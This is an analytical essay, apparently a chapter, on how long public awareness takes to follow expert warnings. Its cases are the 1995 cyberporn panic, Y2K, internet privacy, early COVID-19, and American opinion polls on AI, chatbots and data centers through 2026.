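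Critics online exposed flaws in Rimm's study within days, and CMC Magazine (1995) reported that he had lost his place on a list of witnesses. But according to 21stC's *Cyberporn study*, Senator Charles Grassley had already entered Rimm's study in the Congressional Record and used it to justify his own bill. Most voters and legislators were not online, where the correction spread fastest.

The episode resembles an availability cascade, but there was demand for a law before the cover appeared. In the Times Mirror interviews, which ended before the issue came out, 52% of Americans favoured making it illegal for computer networks to carry pornographic or adult material and 41% opposed it. The Senate had also already approved Senator James Exon's Communications Decency Act in mid-June. Elmer-DeWitt says that Exon had seen some of Rimm's findings before then, so the study may have helped the bill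 in the Senate. The cover then gave supporters a frightening number to quote while Congress finished the bill.

President Clinton signed the act in February 1996. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down its ban on "indecent" material as a violation of free speech. Another provision, Section 230, survived. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and it helped the social media companies of the next decade grow. In 1995 the public argument had been about pornography, and few people outside the industry noticed the provision.

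### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, which meant that many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. The American computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971. Most managers ignored the warning until the 1990s, when Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, became the best-known campaigner for repairs. Companies and governments then spent heavily, about $100 billion in the United States alone by one official estimate. By 1999 hardly any American could have missed the story, and some people stored food and water.

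Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The American military lost some spy satellite data for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. Many people concluded that it had been a false alarm. Those who had done the repairs replied that their work had prevented the failures.

The best evidence that Y2K was a false alarm comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States and had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin made a similar argument about small businesses and schools, many of which had prepared little. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of these countries depended less on old software, and everyone benefited when large suppliers corrected their products. Still, it suggests that much of the spending on minor systems was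 unnecessary, since owners could have repaired them when they failed. That doesn't mean banks could have skipped the work, because engineers who tested financial systems found real date errors.

Specialists had an unusual advantage in this case, because they could tell everyone the exact date of the danger. A manager who doubted the warning could test it by setting a computer's clock forward. Even so, more than two decades passed between Bemer's warning and large-scale repairs, and because the repairs succeeded, the public saw little evidence that they had been worthwhile.

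### Why recognition of the harms came later

Americans worried about computers and privacy before most of them had been online. In a June 1995 Times Mirror Center survey, 20% said they worried a lot that computers and technology were being used to invade their privacy, and 30% said they worried some. But they did not know who was collecting what. Stoll, one of the internet's harshest critics, assured readers of his 1995 book *Silicon Snake Oil* that "simple obscurity" would protect their privacy.

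In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls and obtaining data from large internet companies. Newspapers had reported parts of this in 2005 and 2006, but without them.

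At first most people accepted the tracking of phone records. In a poll by Pew and *The Washington Post* in the first days of the story, 56% called it an acceptable way to investigate terrorism and 41% called it unacceptable. On a broader question about collecting telephone and internet data, approval fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014, while disapproval rose from 44% to 53%. Months of further disclosures may have mattered more than the initial shock. By the winter of 2014–15, 87% of adults had heard at least a little about the surveillance programmes, but only about a third of those had done anything to hide their information from the government. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records.

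Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that only about 300,000 people had installed, because the quiz could also collect information about their friends. *The Guardian* reported the outline in December 2015, but few people noticed. When a former employee described the operation to newspapers in March 2018, it became major news worldwide. By then Donald Trump, whose campaign had hired the company, was president, and people were already arguing about social media's part in his election.

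In April 2018 Gallup found that 43% of Facebook users were very concerned about invasion of privacy, up from 30% in 2011. The Cambridge Analytica scandal cannot account for the whole rise, because the two surveys were seven years apart and Snowden's disclosures came between them. Anger at particular companies did not turn people against the internet. Pew Research Center's *The Web at 25 in the U.S.* (2014) found that, seven months after Snowden's disclosures, 76% of internet users called the internet good for society and 90% called it good for them personally. By January 2018, before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, the share calling it good for society had slipped to 70%.

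One reason for the delay is that people see the internet's benefits when they use it, but not all of its risks. Someone who emails her sister gets a reply the same day, but she can't see a company or an agency copying the data. In 1995, 44% of online users were worried about privacy, compared with 51% of other people. This fits the idea that using the internet reassures people, although online users were also younger and better educated, and people who feared computers may have stayed offline.

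Secrecy explains much of the delay over the NSA, as it did over the atomic bomb. It explains less of the delay over Facebook, whose business openly depended on personal data. Part of that delay appears only if we count from the early internet, when the harm hardly existed. Facebook was founded in 2004 and opened its platform to outside apps in 2007. Recognition took about 11 years from 2007, compared with 25 or more from the early internet. By 2018, leaving Facebook was also hard, because people's friends, photographs and customers were on the site.

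### The dates for the internet and its harms

| Stage | The internet | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1969 for linking distant computers, April 1993 for a network that was easy to use | By 1989, when GAO warned about the exposure of private information |
| Awareness | Probably between April 1994 and June 1995 | By June 1995 in general, 2013 for mass surveillance, 2018 for the harvesting of Facebook data |
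| Expectation | By 1999 | About June 1995 for a general worry |
| Salience | Not reached | Not reached |

The start of the awareness interval is uncertain because the 1994 poll asked about the "Information Superhighway", and some people may have known only the word "internet". The expectation date for the internet comes from a 1999 Pew survey in which about seven in ten Americans called the internet a change for the better. The date for privacy is based on exactly half the sample, so sampling error could change it. The awareness dates for surveillance and Facebook data are the dates of the main disclosures, because no poll recorded when awareness reached half of adults.

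No poll seems to have found as many as a tenth of Americans naming the internet or online privacy as the country's leading problem. For the internet, this is weak evidence about whether Americans recognized its importance, because people rarely list something they enjoy as a problem.

The public became aware of the internet about 25 years after the first computers were linked, but at most a little over two years after the Mosaic browser was released. The shorter figure better reflects how quickly people learn, because in the 1970s and 1980s most people had no computer, no way to connect and little reason to want to.

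## Pandemics: expert warnings and the weeks before March 2020

Americans took years to learn what the internet could do, but most of them changed their minds about COVID-19 within a few weeks in early 2020. By then specialists had been warning of a new pandemic for decades, and of this virus for nearly two months.

General warnings of a pandemic were public long before 2020. In 1960 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, set out how the country should respond to the next influenza pandemic, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, quote a *New York Times* editorial from July 2005 that noted 37 years had passed since the last pandemic and another might be due. But readers could do little with a warning that gave no date, and the best-known American attempt to act before a pandemic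 arrived had gone badly.

### Two false alarms and SARS

In early 1976 an influenza virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The government's vaccine advisers had to decide quickly, partly because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs, had just finished that year's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. Restarting production after that would have taken months. One adviser wanted to stockpile the vaccine, but the committee recommended offering it to everyone. A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

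Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the expected pandemic never came. Doctors noticed what looked like too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government halted the programme in December, and a *New York Times* article called it a "fiasco".

David Sencer, then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), lost his job over the vaccination programme. Thirty years later he and Millar still argued that officials should err on the side of overreaction, because the programme's $137 million was trivial next to the cost of a pandemic. Sencer had a reputation to defend, but this is a good argument for buying the vaccine, though a weaker one for injecting millions of people before a second outbreak had appeared. They reply that the virus might have spread faster than clinics could vaccinate.

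In 2009 a different H1N1 virus spread around the world, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that June. Most cases were mild, governments were left with unused vaccine, and European parliamentarians accused the WHO of exaggerating. The pandemic was less severe than people had feared, but researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, many times the number that laboratories had confirmed. It is hard to say how much these episodes contributed to Americans' scepticism in 2020, when most were too young to remember 1976.

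People in parts of East Asia remembered a more frightening outbreak. In 2003 SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, infected 8,098 people and killed 774, mostly in China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Canada. *Fluctuation of Public Interest in COVID-19 in the United States* (Husain, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) measured the time between the first confirmed COVID-19 case in a place and the point when Google searches for "coronavirus" came close to their peak there. It was less than 15 days in Singapore, South Korea and Hong Kong, 24 days in Italy and 52 days in the United States.

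Experience with past outbreaks probably explains part of this difference, though for South Korea the important outbreak was of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. All three Asian places also had close travel links with China, so their residents had reason to worry sooner. Because Google scores searches against each place's own peak, the very high American peak in March makes any earlier interest there look small.

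Mobility data have a similar problem. *Mobility Changes in Response to COVID-19* (2020) reports a dramatic drop in movement in Hong Kong and Singapore between 24 and 27 January, but many workplaces close for Lunar New Year, which fell on 25 January.

### From the first notice to the middle of March

In China, searches rose slightly on 30 December 2019, when Wuhan's health commission issued an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. *Online Public Attention During the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* links a much larger rise to 20 January, when the prominent lung specialist Zhong Nanshan confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. Official silence explains part of the three-week delay. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

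There was no such silence in the United States. The table compares what officials and specialists were doing with what the American public was doing. The expert forecasts come from *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, by McAndrew and Reich (2022). They surveyed between 15 and 22 infectious disease modellers each week from mid-February to May and published the results as they went. The search figures are from Husain and colleagues, and the remaining public figures are from Gallup, which asked people whether they were worried about catching the virus.

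| Dates | Officials and specialists | American public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 19 January | CDC begins screening passengers at three airports on 17 January | Searches at 0 on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| 20 to 31 January | First American case announced on 21 January; WHO declares an international emergency on 30 January | First small rise in searches |
| 1 to 21 February | Hundreds of infections on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*; first expert survey | Searches decline; 36% worried |
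| 22 February to 8 March | CDC warns on 25 February that the virus will spread in the United States | Searches begin to rise again |
| 9 to 16 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March; experts give a 66% chance of more than 100,000 American deaths in 2020 | Searches reach 99; 60% worried in a poll of 2 to 13 March |

Searches fell in February even though 428 Americans were aboard the *Diamond Princess* and several countries were reporting outbreaks. They fell even in Seattle and New York, where the virus was already spreading undetected. Husain and colleagues partly blame the shortage of tests. In their data, each doubling of confirmed cases went with about six more points of search interest, so people in a country that found few cases would have had less reason to search. The correlation is not strong evidence for this explanation, because cases and searches both rose in March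 and would have been correlated whatever the cause. But without tests, people in February had no local cases to read about.

The experts had the same poor data. In the first four surveys, their median forecast of confirmed cases by the end of the week was on average 51% too low. They also thought tests had found between 6% and 16% of infections, but in some later models the share was as low as 0.1% early in the outbreak.

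The modellers did much better at forecasting how bad the year could get. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of 2020 at about 45%. The actual number was 336,802. A model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. The modellers were often wrong about the following week, so their advantage over the public lay mainly in taking the worst outcomes seriously. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that in the survey of 16 and 17 March their 80% range for cases on 22 March ran from 7,061 to 24,180, while the actual count that day was 33,404.

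### How fast people changed

In a Pew Research Center survey conducted between 10 and 16 March, 70% of American adults considered the outbreak a major threat to the economy and 47% to the health of the population, but only 27% to their own health. In the same week, Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues (2020), in *Know your epidemic, know your response*, asked 5,414 adults in the Understanding America Study, a national panel, about the risks they saw. New infections were more than doubling every three days, so someone who answered on the last day faced at least four times as many new infections as someone who answered on the first. A weekly average therefore does not describe any one day very well.

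Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, surveyed 1,591 Americans between 11 and 16 March, and questioned 375 of the first day's participants again about five days later. Those 375 now thought they were more likely to catch the virus. They also reported washing their hands more, staying at home more and being much less willing to attend gatherings.

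Participants thought the average American was more likely to be infected than they were, a common error called optimism bias, but this gap narrowed slightly over the five days. People who thought they were likely to catch the virus took more precautions, but those who thought it would make them very ill did not, after the researchers accounted for their other beliefs. Wise and colleagues recruited through a paid survey website, and most participants were students, so the levels of worry may not represent the whole country. The change within individuals is more reliable, though the survey cannot show which of that week's events caused it.

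In *Evidence from internet search data shows information-seeking responses* (2020), Bento, Nguyen and colleagues studied a more specific trigger, the announcement of a state's first case. Searches for "coronavirus" rose by about 36% the next day and returned to their earlier level within a week or two. Searches for "coronavirus symptoms" rose by 52%. Searches for hand sanitizer rose by 35% and stayed high, but searches for quarantine, school closures and face masks did not immediately rise.

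Bento and colleagues concluded that the extra attention was short-lived, but their method compares each state with the others on the same date, so it removes any rise in interest that the whole country shared. A state could drop back to "normal" because people elsewhere had become just as interested. The result is good evidence that local news speeds up attention by some days, but it does little to show that people then stopped caring.

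Behaviour changed almost as quickly as opinion. *Mobility Changes in Response to COVID-19* found that movement dropped between 13 and 16 March in all six American states it examined. In New York, a measure of typical travel fell from 5.2 kilometres on 2 March to 31 metres on 23 March. According to *Observed mobility behavior data reveal social distancing inertia* (2020), Americans began travelling less as soon as cases appeared, whether or not their government had told them to, but stopped cutting back after about two weeks even though cases were still rising. The paper attributes this to "inertia", but a simpler explanation, at least partly, is that many of those still travelling had jobs they couldn't do from home.

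### Exponential growth bias

People tend to expect a quantity to keep growing by the same amount when it is really growing by the same percentage. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. If an outbreak starts with N₀ cases and doubles every d days, the number of cases after t days is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

If 100 cases double every three days, they double ten times in thirty days and reach 102,400. Someone who saw 100 new cases in the first three days and expected another 100 every three days would predict 1,100. The outbreak would not look too bad for the first half of the month, with 3,200 cases on day 15, and half of the final total would arrive in the last three days. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* describes a well-known puzzle in which algae double in area every day and cover a pond after 60 days. The algae cover half the pond on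 day 59 and less than 1% on day 53.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies that tested whether this error affected opinion. The studies ran in the second half of March with Americans recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

In the first study, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Conservatives also overestimated the early numbers more, so they were not simply playing down the virus.

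In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that American cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day. Compared with the other half, they made guesses that followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more.

In the third study, all participants were told the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. One group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Its final estimates were 173% higher than the other group's, and it supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

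The third study is the most convincing because both groups had the same facts and differed only in whether they had worked through the arithmetic. In the second study, the instructions may have alarmed people as well as correcting them. The evidence for better estimates is strong in the third study, but the evidence for a change in support is only moderate in both. If the instructions had no effect, differences in support as large as these would occur by chance about once in 40 or 50 attempts. The researchers measured support immediately, so the effect may not have lasted.

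Exponential growth bias is unlikely to be the main reason for the slow American response in February. The modellers in McAndrew and Reich's surveys understood exponential growth well, yet they still underestimated the next week's cases by half. Correcting the public's arithmetic would have helped only if people also had a roughly accurate starting number.

### Tom Hanks, the NBA and Magic Johnson

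On 11 March the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, President Trump restricted travel from Europe in a televised address, and the actor Tom Hanks announced that he had the virus. That evening the National Basketball Association (NBA) suspended its season after a player tested positive. The Associated Press's *NBA suspends season until further notice over coronavirus* (2020) reported that hours earlier most team owners had been leaning towards playing in empty arenas. Hanks and the NBA were the day's top subjects on Google in the United States, with more than ten million searches each, followed by "coronavirus symptoms" with more than five million.

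Neither event can have started the surge in attention, because searches had been climbing sharply since 9 March, when Italy locked down the whole country and American share prices fell by more than 7%. They may well have added to it, but most people heard all this news within a few hours, so researchers cannot separate the effects using national data on searches or travel.

Penn State's *Tom Hanks' COVID-19 diagnosis likely shaped behaviors, thoughts toward virus* describes a survey of 682 people on 12 March by Jessica Gall Myrick and Jessica Fitts Willoughby. Just under 90% had heard about Hanks's diagnosis, and about half of those said it had changed their attitudes or behaviour. People are not very good at identifying what changed their minds, and there were many other possible causes that day. Myrick and Willoughby also took the participants who had not heard the news and showed half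 of them Hanks's announcement and the other half an unrelated post. Those who saw the announcement felt less able to avoid the virus, but only about 4% of the sample had missed the news, so each group had roughly 14 people.

A larger experiment on 13 March avoided some of these problems. Its 213 participants read a few lines about a man with the virus, who was either Hanks or an invented businessman of the same age. Those who read about Hanks rated their own chance of catching the virus almost half a point higher on a seven-point scale and felt more anxious, but they did not think the disease was more serious. This is decent evidence that a case report affects people more when the patient is famous, but it does not show how much Hanks's diagnosis affected the country, since most people had already heard about it.

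The NBA's decision to suspend its season was a different sort of signal, because the league was giving up a great deal of money. Other leagues suspended play or cancelled tournaments the next day. They may have been following the NBA, as in Granovetter's threshold model, in which people wait for enough others to act first, but they were also reading the same news about the virus.

On 7 November 1991, the basketball player Magic Johnson announced that he had HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Much of the public at the time thought of AIDS as a disease of gay men. His announcement is a cleaner case because the disease had been known for ten years and there was no comparable AIDS news that day.

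Two sets of researchers were already collecting data when the announcement came. University of Central Florida's *Magic Johnson and Public Opinion on AIDS and Sex* describes how the political scientist Philip Pollock used a Florida poll to compare people interviewed before and after it. He concluded that the announcement had changed the basis of people's opinions about AIDS. CDC's *Sexual Risk Behaviors of STD Clinic Patients* reports interviews with 283 patients at a Maryland STD clinic. The share with three or more partners in the past three months fell from 32% before the announcement to 21% after it, and the share reporting one-night stands fell from 31% to 20%. Condom use did not change.

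Johnson had especially wanted to reach young people, but the fall in the number of partners occurred only among patients aged 25 or over. Pooled results from other studies show a similar age difference, with adults feeling more vulnerable to HIV after the announcement and children and teenagers feeling less vulnerable. The clinic results are uncertain, though, because only 97 patients gave interviews after the announcement and they were different people from those interviewed before.

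Cardazzi, Martin and Rodriguez (2023), in *Information shocks and celebrity exposure*, isolated Johnson's influence better by comparing places where people had seen more of him with places where they had seen less. AIDS diagnoses among heterosexual men rose sharply but temporarily after the announcement, mostly in the places with more exposure. They estimated that about 800 additional men in cities with NBA teams learned they had AIDS. These men were more likely than others to survive the next ten years, probably because they got treatment earlier. The brief rise in attention had a lasting benefit because people could take a test while they were still worried.

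A famous person's diagnosis seems to affect opinion less once people have made up their minds. *COVID-19 risk perception and hoax beliefs in the US* (Tanase, Kerr and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys taken before and after President Trump announced his own COVID-19 diagnosis on 2 October 2020. It found no difference in how risky people thought the virus was, whatever their politics. Belief that the pandemic was a hoax was somewhat lower after the announcement, but only among conservatives. By October Americans had lived with the virus for seven months, so most of them learned little from another diagnosis.

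### How attention and money faded

In mainland China and Hong Kong, people became less afraid of COVID-19 during 2020 but kept taking precautions. *Trends and Factors Associated With Risk Perception, Anxiety, and Behavior* reports online surveys in China in which the share who saw a high risk fell from 24.7% to 4.7% within about ten days in February, as the epidemic there came under control. In early March, 98% still wore masks when they went out. *Health-Promoting Behaviors, Risk Perceptions, and Attention to COVID-19-Related Information* reports that people in a small Hong Kong sample became less afraid and paid less attention to news of the virus between Lunar New Year and the summer, but took slightly more precautions. Falling attention can therefore mean that people have learned what to do, at least while the danger is still present.

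Later outbreaks in China set off new searches, but none matched the first peak, according to *Geographic social inequalities in information-seeking response to the COVID-19 pandemic in China*. In the United States, Gallup found that 45% of people named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem in April 2020. By late 2022 the share had fallen to a percent or two, although the virus had killed more than a million Americans.

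Funding to prepare for the next pandemic has since declined as well. In March 2025 the US health department cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health agencies, saying that Americans had moved on from COVID-19 years earlier. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines had been among the first available against COVID-19. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Other countries adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed one of the hardest questions, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

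Public boredom, which Downs described in his issue-attention cycle, made the cuts politically easy, but much of the motive was anger. Many Americans still resented lockdowns and vaccine requirements, and some of the officials making the cuts distrusted mRNA vaccines.

### The dates for COVID-19

| Stage | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 1960 for a new pandemic; 20 to 30 January 2020 for this virus | Burney's plan; confirmation of human-to-human spread and the WHO's emergency declaration |
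| Awareness | Probably by mid-February 2020 | 36% were already worried, and others must have heard of the virus without worrying |
| Expectation | 10 to 16 March 2020 | 70% saw a major threat to the economy |
| Salience | March 2020 | 13% named the virus as the leading problem in Gallup's March poll, and 45% in April |

We infer the awareness date from a survey question about worry. The expectation date depends on which effects we count, because slightly less than half of adults saw a major threat to the population's health at that point.

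The public came to expect serious effects about 60 years after Burney's plan and seven or eight weeks after 20 January 2020. Seven or eight weeks is far less than it took for the bomb or the internet. But if cases double every three days, they double 16 times in seven weeks, so one case becomes more than 65,000.

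## Public awareness of AI from 2014 to the summer of 2026

AI became familiar to Americans much more gradually than COVID-19, which went from an obscure notice in Wuhan to the main subject of American life in about eleven weeks. Most Americans had heard of AI before pollsters began asking about it every year. By early 2026 about half used chatbots, and public opinion of AI was less favorable on most measures than it had been a year or two earlier.

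### Before and after ChatGPT

Polls on AI from before ChatGPT are scattered and hard to compare. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans said they were worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten the human race. In Britain, a 2017 poll for the Royal Society found that only 9% of people had heard of "machine learning", the technique behind most modern AI, though most had heard of at least one of its uses, such as speech recognition.

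In the best American series, which starts slightly too late, Pew Research Center has asked people five times how much they have heard or read about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the answers.

| Survey | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July to August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
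| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

The first survey began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 85% of adults had already heard of AI. ChatGPT can hardly have reached so many people so quickly, so awareness of AI must have passed 50% earlier, on a date nobody recorded. Awareness of chatbots passed 50% about two months after the release. In late January 2023, 60% of Americans told Monmouth they had heard of products such as ChatGPT that could hold a conversation and write whole essays.

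The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose seven points from each survey to the next until June 2025, then only one point in the following eight months. It still had room to grow, since almost half of adults said they had heard only a little. In earlier surveys, Pew first explained that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", but it dropped this explanation in 2026. Without it, some people may not have thought of the AI they knew from their phones. If so, the real increase was larger than one point.

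Awareness of chatbots was still rising. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share who had heard a lot about them rose from 28% to 44%, and the share who had heard at least a little rose from 72% to 87%. In February 2026 Pew also asked what kind of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

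Chatbot use also grew quickly. Gottfried and colleagues report that 33% of adults had used a chatbot by August 2024 and that 49% used one in February 2026. The growth may be somewhat understated, because the earlier question was whether people had "ever used" a chatbot and the later one was whether they "ever use" one, which leaves out anyone who tried one once and gave up. Two-thirds of nonusers thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and the most common major reason they gave for not using chatbots was lack of interest.

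### Naming AI as a cause of extinction

People can know about AI without connecting it with catastrophe. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes an attempt to measure whether Americans make that connection unprompted. The Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on extinction risks, asks participants to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. This is stricter than asking whether they have heard of AI, because they have to rank it above most other dangers.

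The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% by the end of August 2026.

Each figure comes from about 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. With samples that small, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, though the two later rises are too big for that. The Observatory suggests that awareness is now growing about as fast as it did after ChatGPT appeared. The monthly rate was 1.25 points in both periods, compared with 0.45 points between April 2024 and December 2025. But the true increase since December could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points, and the slower rate would have produced nearly 4. The evidence that growth has sped up is therefore weak, although there is good evidence that more people think of AI.

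Prolific's participants also tend to be more liberal and better educated than the country, and the Observatory mentions no weighting to correct for this. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, so a liberal sample could exaggerate the trend as well as the level.

Readers of the online forum LessWrong raised two other objections when the Existential Risk Observatory published the 24% figure there. Someone might know the argument about AI and still consider three other causes of extinction more likely. A ranking also doesn't show how likely people think any of these events are, so someone who finds extinction almost unthinkable may still put AI third. The Observatory accepted both points but doubted that either mattered much, because few people seriously worry about three other causes.

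A British survey casts doubt on that reply. In the summer of 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to 1,452 people and weighted the answers by age, education, vote and other traits. Most participants easily listed three causes. Climate change appeared in 58% of lists, nuclear or similar weapons in 42%, pandemics in 37% and AI in 9%. When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes to choose from in 2023, 17% picked AI or robots. Some of the difference may come from people who had never thought of the idea, and some from people who felt silly writing it down.

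Questions that name the danger produce much higher figures. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. That rise is barely larger than sampling error would explain.

### More use and less liking

Opinion of AI also worsened on other measures. In the same YouGov polls, the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% six months later. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

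However, Americans seem to have soured on AI twice since 2022 rather than steadily, first in the months after ChatGPT appeared and again in 2025 and early 2026. The share more concerned than excited about AI grew from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 (Alberto, *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, 2026), but Pew's surveys in between show that almost all of this rise took place by August 2023. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

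The second decline may have ended by the spring. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that in a survey that ended in March, 42% of adults expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 39% in June and July. The difference could be due to chance.

Heavy users of AI like it more than other people do. In the summer survey, 29% of them expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, party, education and several other traits. Yet average opinion got worse as chatbots spread, which suggests that using AI doesn't simply win people over. Enthusiasts probably took up chatbots first, and some users probably changed their minds.

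The turn against AI is clearest among young adults, who use it the most. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Alberto cites another Gallup survey, of people aged 14 to 29, in which excitement about AI fell 18 points in a year even among daily users. The early internet's keenest users did not turn against it in a comparable way. One possible reason is that young adults are now entering the job market and see most directly what chatbots can do.

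### Jobs and electricity bills

Most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs long before the recent decline in public opinion of it. Three-quarters told Gallup in 2023 that it would reduce the number of American jobs within ten years, and 79% said so in 2026. They were less sure that it would affect them. In May 2026 YouGov found 51% at least somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families relied on. The share of workers who thought AI would cut jobs in their own industry even fell, from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

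Campaigners had reason to prefer more concrete subjects to extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 study, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People's reactions to a single message are only a rough guide to what they will do later, but the ranking is consistent with what happened in 2026, when the most active opposition was to data centers.

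Data centers are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, among other things. They need a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) found that in January 2026 a quarter of Americans had heard nothing about them. Many others were unsure of their effects. Data centers were seen as bad for home energy costs by 38% and good by 6%, but more people thought they were good for local jobs than bad.

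Opinion then changed fast. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports results from the news organization Heatmap, which asked registered voters the same question four times. Alberto collects several other polls, including one by Marquette University's law school in Wisconsin and the national survey in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

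| Period | People surveyed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to April 2026 | American voters | Opposed to local construction: 26% to 65% |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | Wisconsin voters | Costs outweigh benefits: 55% to 70% |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | American voters (Heatmap) | Opposed to one nearby: 42% to 51% |
| February to May 2026 | American voters (Heatmap) | 51% to about 70% |
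| May to August 2026 | American voters (Heatmap) | About 70% to 75% |

Heatmap's polls first showed a majority against local data centers in February 2026, and opposition grew fastest between then and May. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed in a survey from 2 to 18 March, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear power plant. It is therefore reasonable to date the national turn against local data centers to February and March, although Wisconsin may have turned a little sooner.

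In the Annenberg survey of February and March, 70% of people who took a side were opposed, close to Gallup's result. The share among all respondents was lower, at 49%, because the survey let people answer "neither support nor oppose". By June and July, 61% of all respondents were opposed and 14% were in favour, so 81% of those who took a side were opposed.

Electricity bills were part of the reason. Meyer (2026) reports in *The Backlash to the Boom* that the share of Americans who blamed data centers for rising power costs grew from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in late May 2026. The complaint had some basis. NationofChange cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that found 130 power-line projects approved in 2024 in seven states solely to connect data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and utilities spread more than 95% of that across all their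 customers. Some personal stories were weaker evidence. One man in upstate New York said his bill had doubled between October 2025 and July 2026, but he was comparing a mild month with a hot one.

When Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned economic costs, including bills, and a similar share worried about traffic or other effects on local life.

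Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% of the opponents knew of a data center near their home. Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026) compares this with Pew's finding that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. Most people had evidently learned of the problem from the news or from each other rather than from experience. The issue was local in that people could imagine a data center on the edge of their own town and ask a county board to stop it.

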